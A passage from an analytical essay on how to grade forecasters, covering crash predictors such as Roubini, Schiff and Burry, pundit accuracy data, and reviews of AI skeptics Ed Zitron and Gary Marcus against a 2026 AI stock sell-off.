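Denrell said in the interview that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That is true only in the second row of the table of 200 forecasters.

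### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

People rarely check crash forecasts in quiet years. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Forecasters can also face severe penalties for failing to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public, though the scientists were eventually acquitted.

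A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if the scorer applies it only to crash years. Forecasters then get the best log score by always giving a crash a 100% probability, whatever they believe.

Giving crashes extra weight has a milder version of the same effect. If a crash year counts w times as much as a quiet year, and the forecaster believes the chance is q, the forecast p with the best expected score is:

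p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a true belief of 10% and crash years counting five times as much, the forecaster should say 36%.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and scored forecasters with a log penalty, where lower is better. The "perfect" forecaster gave the correct odds, while the "extremist" exaggerated every forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 1.22 and the extremist 5.90. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better even under this penalty, scoring 1.88 to the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

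A scorer who cares mainly about disasters can use a different rule. When nothing extreme happens, it grades only the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome. When something extreme happens, it also grades how well the forecast described the event. Under one such rule, the perfect forecaster scored 0.164 and the extremist 2.205, so the rule again penalized the extremist heavily for false alarms.

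The dilemma disappears when events are highly predictable, because a good forecaster will then have predicted the disaster as clearly as the extremist did. Crashes aren't highly predictable, so any assessment of a crash forecaster must include their forecasts for years without a crash.

### Roubini, Schiff and Burry after 2008

Roubini, Schiff and Burry became famous for predicting the 2008 crisis, and all three kept forecasting. Nobody has taken a random sample of their forecasts. Keohane collected Roubini's mistakes, and Roubini lists his own successes on his website. So the counts below show what kinds of forecasts the three made, but don't reliably measure how often they were right.

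| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roubini | Oct 2008 | Markets will have to close for a week or two | They stayed open | Miss |
| Roubini | Jan 2009 | Oil stays below $40 all year | Almost $80 by December | Miss |
| Roubini | Jan 2009 | Rich countries stay in recession through 2010 | The US recession ended in June 2009 | Miss |
| Roubini | Mar 2009 | S&P 500 falls below 600 that year | Lowest close 677, year-end 1,115 | Miss |
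| Roubini | May 2014 | Economic risks have receded | No US recession until 2020 | Hit |
| Roubini | Sept 2022 | A long US recession starts by year-end | No recession | Miss |
| Roubini | Aug 2024 | No US downturn is coming | None in the next year | Hit |
| Schiff | 2008 | Gold reaches $2,000 by 2009 | Peak of about $1,200 | Miss |
| Schiff | 2008 | Gold reaches $5,000 by 2013 | Peak of about $1,900 | Miss |
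| Schiff | Dec 2010 | US markets crash in 2011 | S&P 500 fell 19%, then ended the year flat | Miss |
| Schiff | About 2011 | The economy and the dollar collapse by 2012 | Neither did | Miss |
| Schiff | July 2012 | Gold reaches $5,000, no date | About $2,600 at the end of 2024 | Open |
| Schiff | Aug 2022 | A crisis worse than 2008, no date | None by the end of 2024 | Open |

Three of Roubini's misses come from Keohane, and his forecast of a recession through 2010 comes from the *Telegraph*, via Crossing Wall Street. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would have done better on the recession, because American recessions since 1945 had lasted about a year on average and this one was already 13 months old when he made the forecast.

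Both of Roubini's correct forecasts were optimistic. At a conference in 2014, he said that next to Schiff, people should call him "Dr. Boom", Fortune (2014) reported. In August 2024, he dismissed fears of a downturn and joked that markets had predicted ten of the last three recessions, according to Fortune (2024). These forecasts deserve little credit for accuracy, because a US recession begins in only about one year in seven, but they are good evidence against the charge that he always predicts a crash.

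Schiff has a weaker answer to that charge. *Gold* (2015), on MutualFunds.com, describes an academic project that graded 17 of his predictions, some from before the crisis. Five were right, ten were wrong and two were incomplete. The two incomplete ones later failed, so 29% were right. In 2022 he warned of a crisis worse than 2008 and forecast higher inflation, then an implosion of the dollar (Christian, 2022, *A Worse Financial Crisis than 2008?*), but US inflation had already peaked that June.

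Schiff's famous correct call may not have helped his clients. Shedlock (2009), in *Peter Schiff was Wrong*, wrote that people who said they had invested with Schiff reported losses of 40 to 70% in 2008. Schiff had expected the rest of the world to escape an American slump, so he favored foreign shares, and many of those fell further than American ones. Shedlock worked for a competing firm, and Schiff called the article misleading and an attempt to take his clients, but he didn't dispute that the foreign shares and currencies he favored had fallen sharply that year.

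Burry's record is better than his critics suggest. *Folly of Forecasts, Big Short Edition* (2023) reprints a list by the investor Adam Khoo of eight bearish statements and bets since 2015. The S&P 500 rose after all seven for which Khoo had a result. But a one-year return can be positive even if the market crashed during the year. The next table leaves out a comment about the timing of the market's low and two bets, because a bet can be a hedge. It adds a warning from June 2021 that Fortune (2022) reported.

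| Burry's warning | S&P 500 about a year later | Did it fall 20% from a high within the year? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | +11% | No |
| May 2017 | +19% | No |
| September 2019 | +15% | Yes, by 34% |
| February 2021 | +16% | No |
| June 2021 | −12% | Yes, by 24% |
| January 2023 | +17% by August | No |

The S&P 500 entered 11 bear markets between 1950 and 2024, which is about a 15% chance in any given year, so six warnings made at random would have predicted roughly one. Burry's six predicted two, but a pandemic caused the 2020 fall, whereas he had blamed index funds.

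A forecaster who gave the base rate of 15% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.26 on these six warnings. Burry gave no probabilities. If his warnings meant 70%, he scored 0.36, which is clearly worse. If they meant 50%, he scored 0.25, about the same as the base rate. His warnings about shares therefore seem to have done no better than the base rate and may have done much worse.

He was right about some other things. In September 2022 he said the market had not hit bottom, and the low came that October, though Khoo compared the forecast with a 21% gain over the next 11 months. Graffeo (2021), in *Michael Burry says the market is on the brink of collapse*, described a Reddit user's check of 15 years of Burry's forecasts. After 2008, the only one the user felt sure was right was a March 2021 warning about Bitcoin. Bitcoin lost most of its value by the end of 2022, but two years later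 it was well above its price on the day of the warning.

His forecast of a multi-year recession, which Fortune (2022) reported that November, was wrong. In January 2023 he tweeted "Sell", and Moneyzine notes that in March he admitted he had been wrong to say so.

Meanwhile his fund did well. *Michael Burry vs SPY and QQQ* puts its return at 21% a year over the five years to October 2023, compared with 10% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over ten years the gap was smaller, 14% against 12%. Hedge funds don't have to publish their returns, so these figures may be estimates from public filings. If the figures are roughly right, someone who copied his investments would have done far better than someone who sold everything whenever he tweeted.

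### Grades for market pundits

The largest collection of grades is CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026). Its original study covered 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts, collected between 2005 and 2012. Their average accuracy was 47.4%.

CXO compares each forecast with the S&P 500's return over the period the forecaster seems to have meant, and allows for the market's usual rise. A bullish six-month forecast counts as wrong if the index gains only 1%, because 4% is normal. The method has weaknesses, most of which CXO acknowledges. Grading vague forecasts requires judgment, weekly forecasts by the same person overlap, and experts graded in different years faced different markets.

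Some of the records are also very short. The top expert, David Nassar, was right on 30 of 44 forecasts, or 68%, but those forecasts cover only 18 months, according to Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* Someone guessing by coin flip would do that well about 1% of the time. If 68 people each made 44 guesses this way, there is a better than even chance that at least one would match Nassar.

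*Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, ranked financial forecasters. When they gave more weight to specific and long-range forecasts, John Buckingham rose from 11th place to first, based on 17 forecasts. They concluded that some forecasters had done very well but most were no better than chance.

A newer set of CXO grades covers predictions since 2022. By December 2, 2026, the 21 graded experts had been right 42% of the time, and only one of them, Ed Yardeni, had beaten a rule of always being bullish, which scored 62%. As bearish calls of any kind scored just 23%, it is fairer to compare each expert with what their mix of bullish and bearish calls would normally earn:

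| Expert | Share of calls that were bullish | Right | Expected from that mix | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 78% | 71% | 53% | +17 |
| Lance Roberts | 18% | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Marc Faber | 14% | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Jeremy Grantham | 0% | 19% | 23% | −4 |
| Tom Lee | 93% | 43% | 59% | −16 |

Lee, a bull, and Roberts, a bear, have similar raw accuracy, but Roberts timed his calls much better. None of Grantham's 52 counted calls was bullish, and he did slightly worse than bearishness alone would explain.

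Eight experts appear in both sets of grades, and the correlation between their old and new scores is about 0.6. With only eight people, that could easily be chance, and much of it probably comes from temperament rather than lasting differences in skill. Steven Jon Kaplan, for instance, scored 32% in the first study and 14% in the second, in which 2% of his calls were bullish.

Forecasters' own lists of their calls are a poor substitute for such grades. Robert Prechter's firm, Elliott Wave International, presents decades of its "historic" calls in *Stock Market Highlights*, but CXO ranked Prechter last of 68 forecasters, with 21% right. The firm does acknowledge that its worst mistakes came from being bearish while a manic market still had further to rise.

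Following the average forecast can be more accurate than following any individual's, but the average is least useful in a crash. The CFA Institute cites research by Ritong Qu, Allan Timmermann and Yinchu Zhu in which the consensus of economists beat even the most skilled individual economist. Bailey and colleagues cite an analysis by Nir Kaissar showing that Wall Street strategists overestimated the S&P 500's level at the end of 2008 by 64%.

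### When a correct call means more

Naming the right cause as well as the right year is much harder to do by luck. If guessers have a one in five chance of also naming the right cause, and skilled forecasters have a four in five chance, about four of each remain from the 24 forecasters who named the right year. The share with skill rises from 21% to 51%.

The cause should come from evidence the forecaster gathered before the crash. Sohn had evidence too, but one jeans company is weak evidence about national inflation. Roubini's explanation changed. RealClearMarkets' *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (2010) recounts that he spent several years mainly predicting a run on the dollar before he turned to housing in late 2006. The change may have been good judgment, since he followed the evidence, but it makes his earlier warnings weaker evidence of his skill.

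This kind of skill may not carry over to a new subject. Burry's study of sub-prime loans gave him no special insight into index funds or the timing of recessions. A reader deciding whether to trust his next warning can look for the same kind of work behind it. A skeptical client could have checked his mortgage forecast in 2005 by looking at the loans, but his tweet that said "Sell" included no analysis to check.

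## AI skeptics' forecasts about the technology and the companies

Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus have each written enough about AI for others to check their records claim by claim. In 2026 Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions, and a Hacker News user had language models grade more than 2,000 of Marcus's claims. Zitron's forecasts about the technology and the companies have mostly failed. Marcus has done better, mainly on specific faults in AI systems. His predictions about the consequences of those faults have been less accurate.

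### How Luu chose the predictions

Luu began reviewing Zitron's predictions after seeing a Reddit post that mocked the failed ones. The post came from a forum for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, and Luu couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly. For an earlier review of futurists, he had read whole books, stopping when an author began to repeat himself. Zitron repeats himself so often that this method would have yielded only a few predictions, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, without asking it to favor hits or misses, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

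Luu then removed some of the entries, a few of them because he thought ChatGPT had misread the post, usually in a way that would have counted against Zitron. He also dropped claims that were unfalsifiable, still unresolved, or almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit user marked this as a miss because OpenAI hadn't collapsed. OpenAI had raised the money, so the prediction was correct, but Luu left it out because any company that spends more than it earns must raise money or close.

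He concluded that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything" that remained.

### Meta, Gemini and Cursor

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He argued that Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Operating profit growth, first half of 2026 |
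|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

All three companies grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, so the claim that they had run out of ways to grow was false. A defender could still say that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, which no financial results can disprove. Zitron's evidence against Meta included a fall in Facebook's monthly users, as estimated by Similarweb, an outside firm that tracks web traffic. Luu considers such estimates too inaccurate to show a small decline, and most other estimates showed an increase.

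The table partly supports a different skeptical argument. Someone who said in 2024 that Meta's spending would grow faster than its sales would have a decent case today. Meta's revenue grew by 30% and its profit by only 10%, which means its costs rose by about 45%.

Zitron was just as sure about Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google was aiming for 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called that number unrealistic and wrote that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should have been fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million. User counts are weak evidence of demand, since Google can put Gemini in front of people who never asked for it. But Zitron had accused Google of shoving AI everywhere, so he had good reason to expect a high number.

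Zitron also thought that Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, was dying and would have to sell itself cheaply. He said that a price as high as $10 billion was not plausible. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), which quotes this entry from Luu's list, reports that Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026. Buyers can overpay in a boom, so the sale doesn't prove that Cursor is worth that much, but Zitron's forecast was about the price, which was six times the figure he had called implausible.

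### From weak demand to fraud

In a January 2025 interview, WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, Zitron said there had "not actually been much behind" OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. OpenAI's revenue was then about $1 billion a quarter. By March 2026 it reported $2 billion a month, six times that rate. Anthropic's monthly revenue rose from about $700 million in December 2025 to well over $2 billion in April 2026.

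The Argument describes how Zitron's case changed as these figures grew. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses had little use for AI, and he quoted companies that said it had added nothing to their sales. By 2026 he was focusing on fraud. He suspected that OpenAI counted the value of free usage as revenue, but admitted he had no proof.

Evidence can settle an accusation of fraud. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which requires audited accounts, and those are a far better test than an outsider's reconstruction. Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and treated the gap between that and the company's figures as suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that Zitron's spreadsheet skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Another reader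 noticed that it included February 30. With the errors fixed, the company's figures were consistent.

Zitron could have made a stronger argument from the published figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI made money running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. If competition keeps forcing companies to replace models that quickly, they could have enormous sales and still lose money. As The Argument points out, Zitron can't easily use this reasoning because he has already dismissed the revenue figures as false.

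He also argues that the companies are building far too many data centers and that many of those data centers aren't getting built. Each claim is partly true, but the second makes overbuilding less of a problem.

### Claims that models had stopped improving

In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The Hacker News user simianwords has collected other statements by Zitron from that year, without links to the originals. In one, he saw no sign that the design behind current models could do "significantly more than it currently does". In another, he said that waiting a year wouldn't truly fix AI video.

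Zitron's reasons were not silly. He thought that hallucinations had fallen about as far as they could, which would hold models at their 2024 level. He also thought that AI companies were running out of fresh text to train on. Both problems existed, but developers found ways around them:

1. A model writes some code, and a program runs it.
2. If the code fails, the program returns the error to the model, which tries again.
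3. The loop continues until the code passes its tests, so a mistake in the first draft matters much less.
4. Developers also set the model large numbers of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and train it to repeat what worked. This needs no new text from the internet.

Luu described the loop in 2024, when he wasn't a heavy user of AI. That counts against the defense that nobody could have foreseen the improvements.

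Zitron has also denied improvements after they happened. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", although reasoning models had come out a few months earlier. In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Taken literally, the two statements imply that models hardly changed between December 2023 and January 2026. Luu acknowledges that people exaggerate in conversation, and that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. But even read loosely, the statements allow for very little progress.

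One person who replied to simianwords defended the forecast that models would improve only "in a linear fashion", because scores on most tests rise in roughly a straight line. Whether growth looks linear depends on the test, since a score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long, while a measure with no upper limit can. The evaluation group METR found exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can finish, though Luu thinks this measure is misleading. The case against Zitron holds without it, because models have passed the limit he predicted.

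By late 2026, AI models had improved so much that nobody could reasonably say they had peaked in 2024. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Luu used them to build a new text-search engine with its own compiler, then used that engine to speed up a widely used search tool. This took minutes of his own time, and he estimates that hiring people to do it would once have cost more than $1 million. In mathematics, AI is solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. People also use AI-generated video for a good deal of cheap commercial work. According to The Argument, by April 2026 running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what it had when GPT-4 came out. Model output still includes made-up information and needs checking.

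### How far to trust Luu's review

Luu clearly strongly dislikes Zitron's work. He repeatedly calls it nonsense, compares it to a compiler full of bugs, and speculates about what sort of person would find it convincing. He also discloses that he doesn't work for an AI company and owns AI shares mostly through ordinary index funds.

Luu may also be a strict grader. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7% on a set of predictions for which Kurzweil had claimed 86%, while the volunteers who graded Kurzweil for Armstrong were much more lenient. A more lenient grader might have counted a few more of Zitron's forecasts as correct.

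Even a lenient grader would mark Zitron's forecasts about Meta, Gemini and Cursor wrong, but the scores for his vaguer statements depend more on who grades them. Luu corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron was probably writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5, and Luu expects that other errors remain.

The choice of predictions is a bigger weakness. Nobody knows why ChatGPT picked the ones it did, and a model that searches the web will tend to find statements that people have already argued about. Critics share Zitron's failures widely, so the list may contain too many of them. Luu gives examples of the predictions he removed but doesn't say how many there were. His review is therefore good evidence that Zitron made several confident and badly wrong forecasts, but it doesn't reliably show what share of his forecasts failed.

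Luu also infers a lot of certainty from Zitron's insults, and would put some of the forecasts at "6 9s or above", meaning at least 99.9999%. Under the log score, the penalty for a miss is 13.8 points at that level and 2.3 points at 90%. It seems fairer to treat "someone should have been fired" as about 90 or 95%. Zitron would still score badly, but a single forecast worded as an insult wouldn't dominate his total.

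The review has the least evidence on the financial claims. Luu writes that a company's collapse is "pretty uninteresting" to him compared with what the models can do, and that he included financial predictions for completeness. He also published before the autumn sell-off; Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* discussed the review at the start of September 2026. Luu allowed that some AI companies might lose value later, so a fall in their shares wouldn't contradict him.

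### Fewer dates, and Zitron's own account

Zitron's forecasts have become harder to check over time. Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, but most of the later ones he saw were either untestable or still open. Luu suspects that Zitron stopped giving dates because the earlier ones had gone badly. Zitron says it is more useful to explain what would make the bubble pop than to predict when it will. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he admits he is "hesitant to make any direct timelines" because markets are behaving irrationally.

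Forecasting a crash by its conditions instead of its date is respectable if the conditions are specific. "OpenAI fails to raise money at its previous valuation" can turn out true or false without a date. A condition such as "people realize that AI doesn't work" is too vague to test, because someone can always say that people haven't realized it yet.

In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron lists his earlier calls, including the bubble in NFTs (digital collectibles that soared and then collapsed in value) and the "made-up" panic over quiet quitting, or employees doing only the minimum at work. He adds that he sensed something was wrong at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX several months before it failed, "though not as clearly as I wished". The FTX warning is the most impressive of these because fraud is hard to see from outside, and it may help explain why he now looks for fraud at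 OpenAI. But he leaves out his failures, and his argument about quiet quitting criticized a trend in the press, so there is no outcome to check.

When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said that he had learned a lot in two years, as Pixel Envy recounts. In the same interview, he estimated that language models are a $30 billion-a-year industry once "all of the insane financialization" is gone. OpenAI's reported revenue alone was $24 billion a year in March 2026, and simianwords puts Anthropic's at $40 billion. Zitron can reply that much of this money comes from investors' subsidies and will disappear. To make that a forecast, he would need to say which revenue counts and give a date by which the rest will be gone.

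He has been less analytical in explaining his certainty. When a radio program asked how he could be so sure of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul," according to a Wired profile excerpted by Longreads (2025). His day job, also described in the profile, is running a public relations firm whose clients have included AI companies. That work makes it hard to accuse him of simply hating the industry, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

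Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complained that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". His complaint is fair for forecasts of a crash, which can come true late, but it doesn't apply to the forecasts about Gemini's users and Cursor's price, because their outcomes are already known.

### Grading 2,218 claims with language models

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, covers the 474 posts Marcus had published on his Substack since May 2022. Language models extracted 2,218 claims from the posts and scored each against the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

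Claude, Anthropic's model, gave every claim a verdict using its own judgment. As a cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' published documents. A final step reconciled the results, but no human checked the verdicts.

Among the claims that the evidence could settle, Marcus was right more often than wrong, but his record varied a lot by subject. The two models marked 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. They agreed most clearly on his claims about a bubble and about security flaws, and he did well on the latter. He did worst on claims that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, was hitting a wall. According to davegoldblatt, Marcus made more of those claims even as the evidence against them accumulated.

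The 41% is too harsh if it counts crash forecasts with no deadline as contradicted, because those were still open in March 2026. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, added "yet" after quoting the analysis as saying that the crash hadn't come.

Other commenters thought the grading was too generous, because so many claims were obvious. One supported claim was that "a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". Marcus was presumably making a fair complaint about an AI-generated picture, but he ran little risk of being wrong. If hundreds of claims are like this, the overall hit rate is very weak evidence of his judgment. A related objection was that the models graded each claim separately. If Marcus used four true statements about unreliable chatbots to support a false one about where the industry is heading, he would score 80%.

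A more serious problem is that the data file doesn't cite evidence for its verdicts. One entry marks as supported the claim that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software mislead customers and may cause deaths. There is evidence for that, including investigations by the US road-safety regulator, but the file cites none of it. When a commenter pointed this out, davegoldblatt agreed and called the data "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

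Using a second model only partly solves this, because models often disagree about facts. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five AI systems to label about 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. Pairs of systems chose the same label between 53% and 75% of the time, and the highest figure was for two versions of the same model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 65%. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.53 if each label were equally likely. Some of the disagreement is only between "true" and "mostly true", but a person still needs to check a claim that one model marks as supported before anyone relies on it.

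The grading is still useful for finding patterns. Marcus's claims about specific faults scored much better than his claims about the consequences of those faults, and the difference is probably too large to result from noisy verdicts.

### Marcus's own score

Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 on his high-confidence predictions for 2025. If "high confidence" means 90%, he should have expected about 15 to be right, so he was well calibrated. Without the two near-certain claims, about copyright lawsuits and the workforce, his score is still at least 14 out of 15.

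The score depends on how he worded the other predictions. In several, he predicted that an existing problem, such as hallucinations or poor reasoning, would "continue to haunt" generative AI. These would have been wrong only if the problem had vanished within a year, which very few people expected. He could have made a harder prediction by giving a number, such as an error rate on a named test that no model would beat by December.

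His prediction about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) came closer to a real disagreement. He said that agents would be endlessly hyped in 2025 but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. Coding agents became popular that year, so whether he was right depends on whether programming counts as a very narrow use. It is only one kind of work, but The Argument estimates that American companies spend about $250 billion a year on salaries for programmers and software testers, a larger market than "very narrow" would have suggested to an investor.

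### Failures that later models fixed

For years, Marcus has published questions that AI models get wrong. In 2020 he listed simple ones that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had failed, and argued that researchers should try other approaches. GPT-3 got most of them right. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published a list of questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 answered most of those correctly. In early 2025 he posted a new set of mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT. By then, paying customers already had a reasoning model that could answer the same questions correctly.

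The lists were accurate when he wrote them, and developers could learn from them. But they did badly as forecasts, because he used each one to argue that the existing approach couldn't fix such errors, and within a few years its successors had fixed most of them.

Marcus could reply that the approach changed. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that "pure scaling", or making models bigger and training them on more data, has failed to produce artificial general intelligence, and notes that companies had invested roughly half a trillion dollars on the premise that it would. He was right on the narrow point about pure scaling. The big gains since 2024 owe a lot to training on checkable tasks and to letting models run code and use other software. One commenter on frontpage argued that today's agents are the hybrid Marcus has recommended for years,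 a neural network working with ordinary rule-following programs.

If that is correct, he deserves some credit for the approach he recommended. It also makes his pessimism about the products harder to defend, because companies added what he said was missing and the products got much better.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage avoids most of these arguments, because the two men wrote down the tasks and the deadline in advance. The list has ten tasks:

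- follow a new film well enough to know when to laugh, and sum it up without spoilers
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
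- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000), while Marcus needs only a 9% chance.

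Brundage therefore set himself a very hard test. If the ten tasks were independent, AI would need an almost 90% chance of completing each one for him to have a 91% chance of getting at least eight. They aren't independent, since a better model helps with all of them, but he loses if more than two fail. If judges refused to give any AI a Pulitzer or an Oscar, that alone would account for two failures.

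The bet is still open, and AI has moved faster on some tasks than Marcus seemed to expect in 2025. Language models can already turn long stretches of mathematics into computer-checked proofs, so the last task looks close to done. Recent results in mathematics also make a Nobel-level discovery much more plausible than it seemed when the two men made the bet. The coding task is harder to judge. Models write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but hardly any program of that length is free of bugs, whoever wrote it. Marcus could win the bet on the bug-free requirement alone, even if most programmers have stopped writing code by hand.

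## The AI bubble forecasts against the 2026 sell-off

Under the 40% definition, chip shares crashed in November 2026, while the wider market had only a correction. But the chip index had risen so much beforehand that even its lowest point was higher than on any day in 2024 or 2025, when the best-known skeptics gave their warnings. The most detailed of those warnings, Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027*, has about 11 weeks left before its deadline, and most of its conditions are still unresolved.

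### How far prices had fallen by December 4

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record close of 27,599.79 on October 6, according to Morningstar's *NASDAQ Composite Falls 0.39% to 25366.09* (2026). On November 20 it fell 5.28% and closed below its level at the start of the year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports a December 4 close of 24,186.78, 12% below the record.

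| Index | Record close | Around November 20 | December 4 | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | October | 10–13% below | 5–9% below | 10% |
| Nasdaq Composite | October 6 | 16–20% below | 12% below | 10% |
| PHLX Semiconductor (chip makers) | June 22 | About 43% below | 36% below | 10%, 20% and 40% |

The ranges are estimates from daily and weekly percentage changes. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the Nasdaq, briefly traded more than 20% below its high on November 20, as Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported.

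Showing that the chip index crashed also takes some arithmetic. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese business newspaper, put the index at 8,847 on November 20, when it was down 6% for the day. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) reports that it ended that day down 10.73%, so it must have closed near 8,400, below the 40% line of 8,781.

The index soon rose back above the crash threshold. By November 30 it was 35.5% below its record, so a scorer who uses only month-end prices would not have recorded a crash. On December 4 it fell 6.4%, and another fall of that size would take it back below the threshold.

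Few forecasters said in advance whether "AI shares" meant the chip index, which skeptics will want to use, or the Nasdaq, which boosters will prefer. The chip index is closer to the industry run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied. It more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June 22, and after a rise like that, a crash within two years is slightly more likely than not. Even after the crash, the index was up 33% for the year at the end of November (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

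### What investors were worried about

Most reports attributed the sell-off mainly to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify the money spent on chips and data centers. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described this doubt as a deeper concern than the news about any single company.

The December 4 fall followed a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's sales. At the end of November, sales were running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Its latest model, GPT-6.2, had received a muted response.

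Other things were going wrong at the same time:

- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned suddenly in November and then returned. Senators questioned him on December 3 about company chips that had reached China, and the next day Nvidia missed the deadline for filing its quarterly report.
- The US government was paying about 5% a year to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again within days. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, which hurts AI companies even if nothing about AI has changed.
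- War with Iran had pushed up oil prices and inflation.

Daily market reports are weak evidence about causes, because reporters have to explain every fall within hours. Still, AI shares fell much more than the rest of the market. On December 4 more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, although the index lost 1.5%. Interest rates and oil would have hurt a much wider range of companies, so the main cause was probably specific to AI.

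Skeptics deserve partial credit on the cause of the sell-off. They said revenue would be too small for the spending, which is what investors now fear. But in 2024 Zitron expected revenue to disappoint because he thought the models had stopped improving and businesses had little use for them. Since July 2025, OpenAI's monthly revenue has grown from about $1 billion to about $4.2 billion. So there is plenty of demand, and the dispute is now over whether revenue will be enough to pay for what the companies have ordered.

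During the sell-off, Anthropic became the first leading AI lab to go public. It priced its shares at $83, and they reached $115 on November 19, their first day of trading. Other AI shares fell that day on worries that the boom was over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were at $91.88 by November 27, 11% above the offer price.

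### The warnings and their dates

The investor Jeremy Grantham wrote in March 2024 that AI was a bubble within a larger bubble in US shares. He expected it to deflate at least for a while but gave no date. He also thought AI might eventually change the world, as railways and the internet had.

Zitron published *The Subprime AI Crisis* in September 2024, also without a date.

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies would begin to fall that year. They rose instead, and OpenAI's went from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. At the end of 2025, he predicted that people would look back on that year as the peak of the bubble.

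The second forecast is wrong if "peak" means the highest prices, since both the Nasdaq and the chip index reached their record highs in 2026. But Marcus had allowed for prices to rise further before they fell, which makes the claim very hard to refute. He can point to Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI. He singled out the excitement over its shares in September 2025 as the beginning of the end, and by December 4, 2026, the shares were at their lowest price in more than three years.

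The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that shares in AI companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. This warning can't be scored as a forecast, because the risk can increase without a correction following, and the Bank gave no probability. The Bank was advising banks and investors to check that they could survive a fall, which would have cost them little.

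### The conditions in *AI Bubble 2027*

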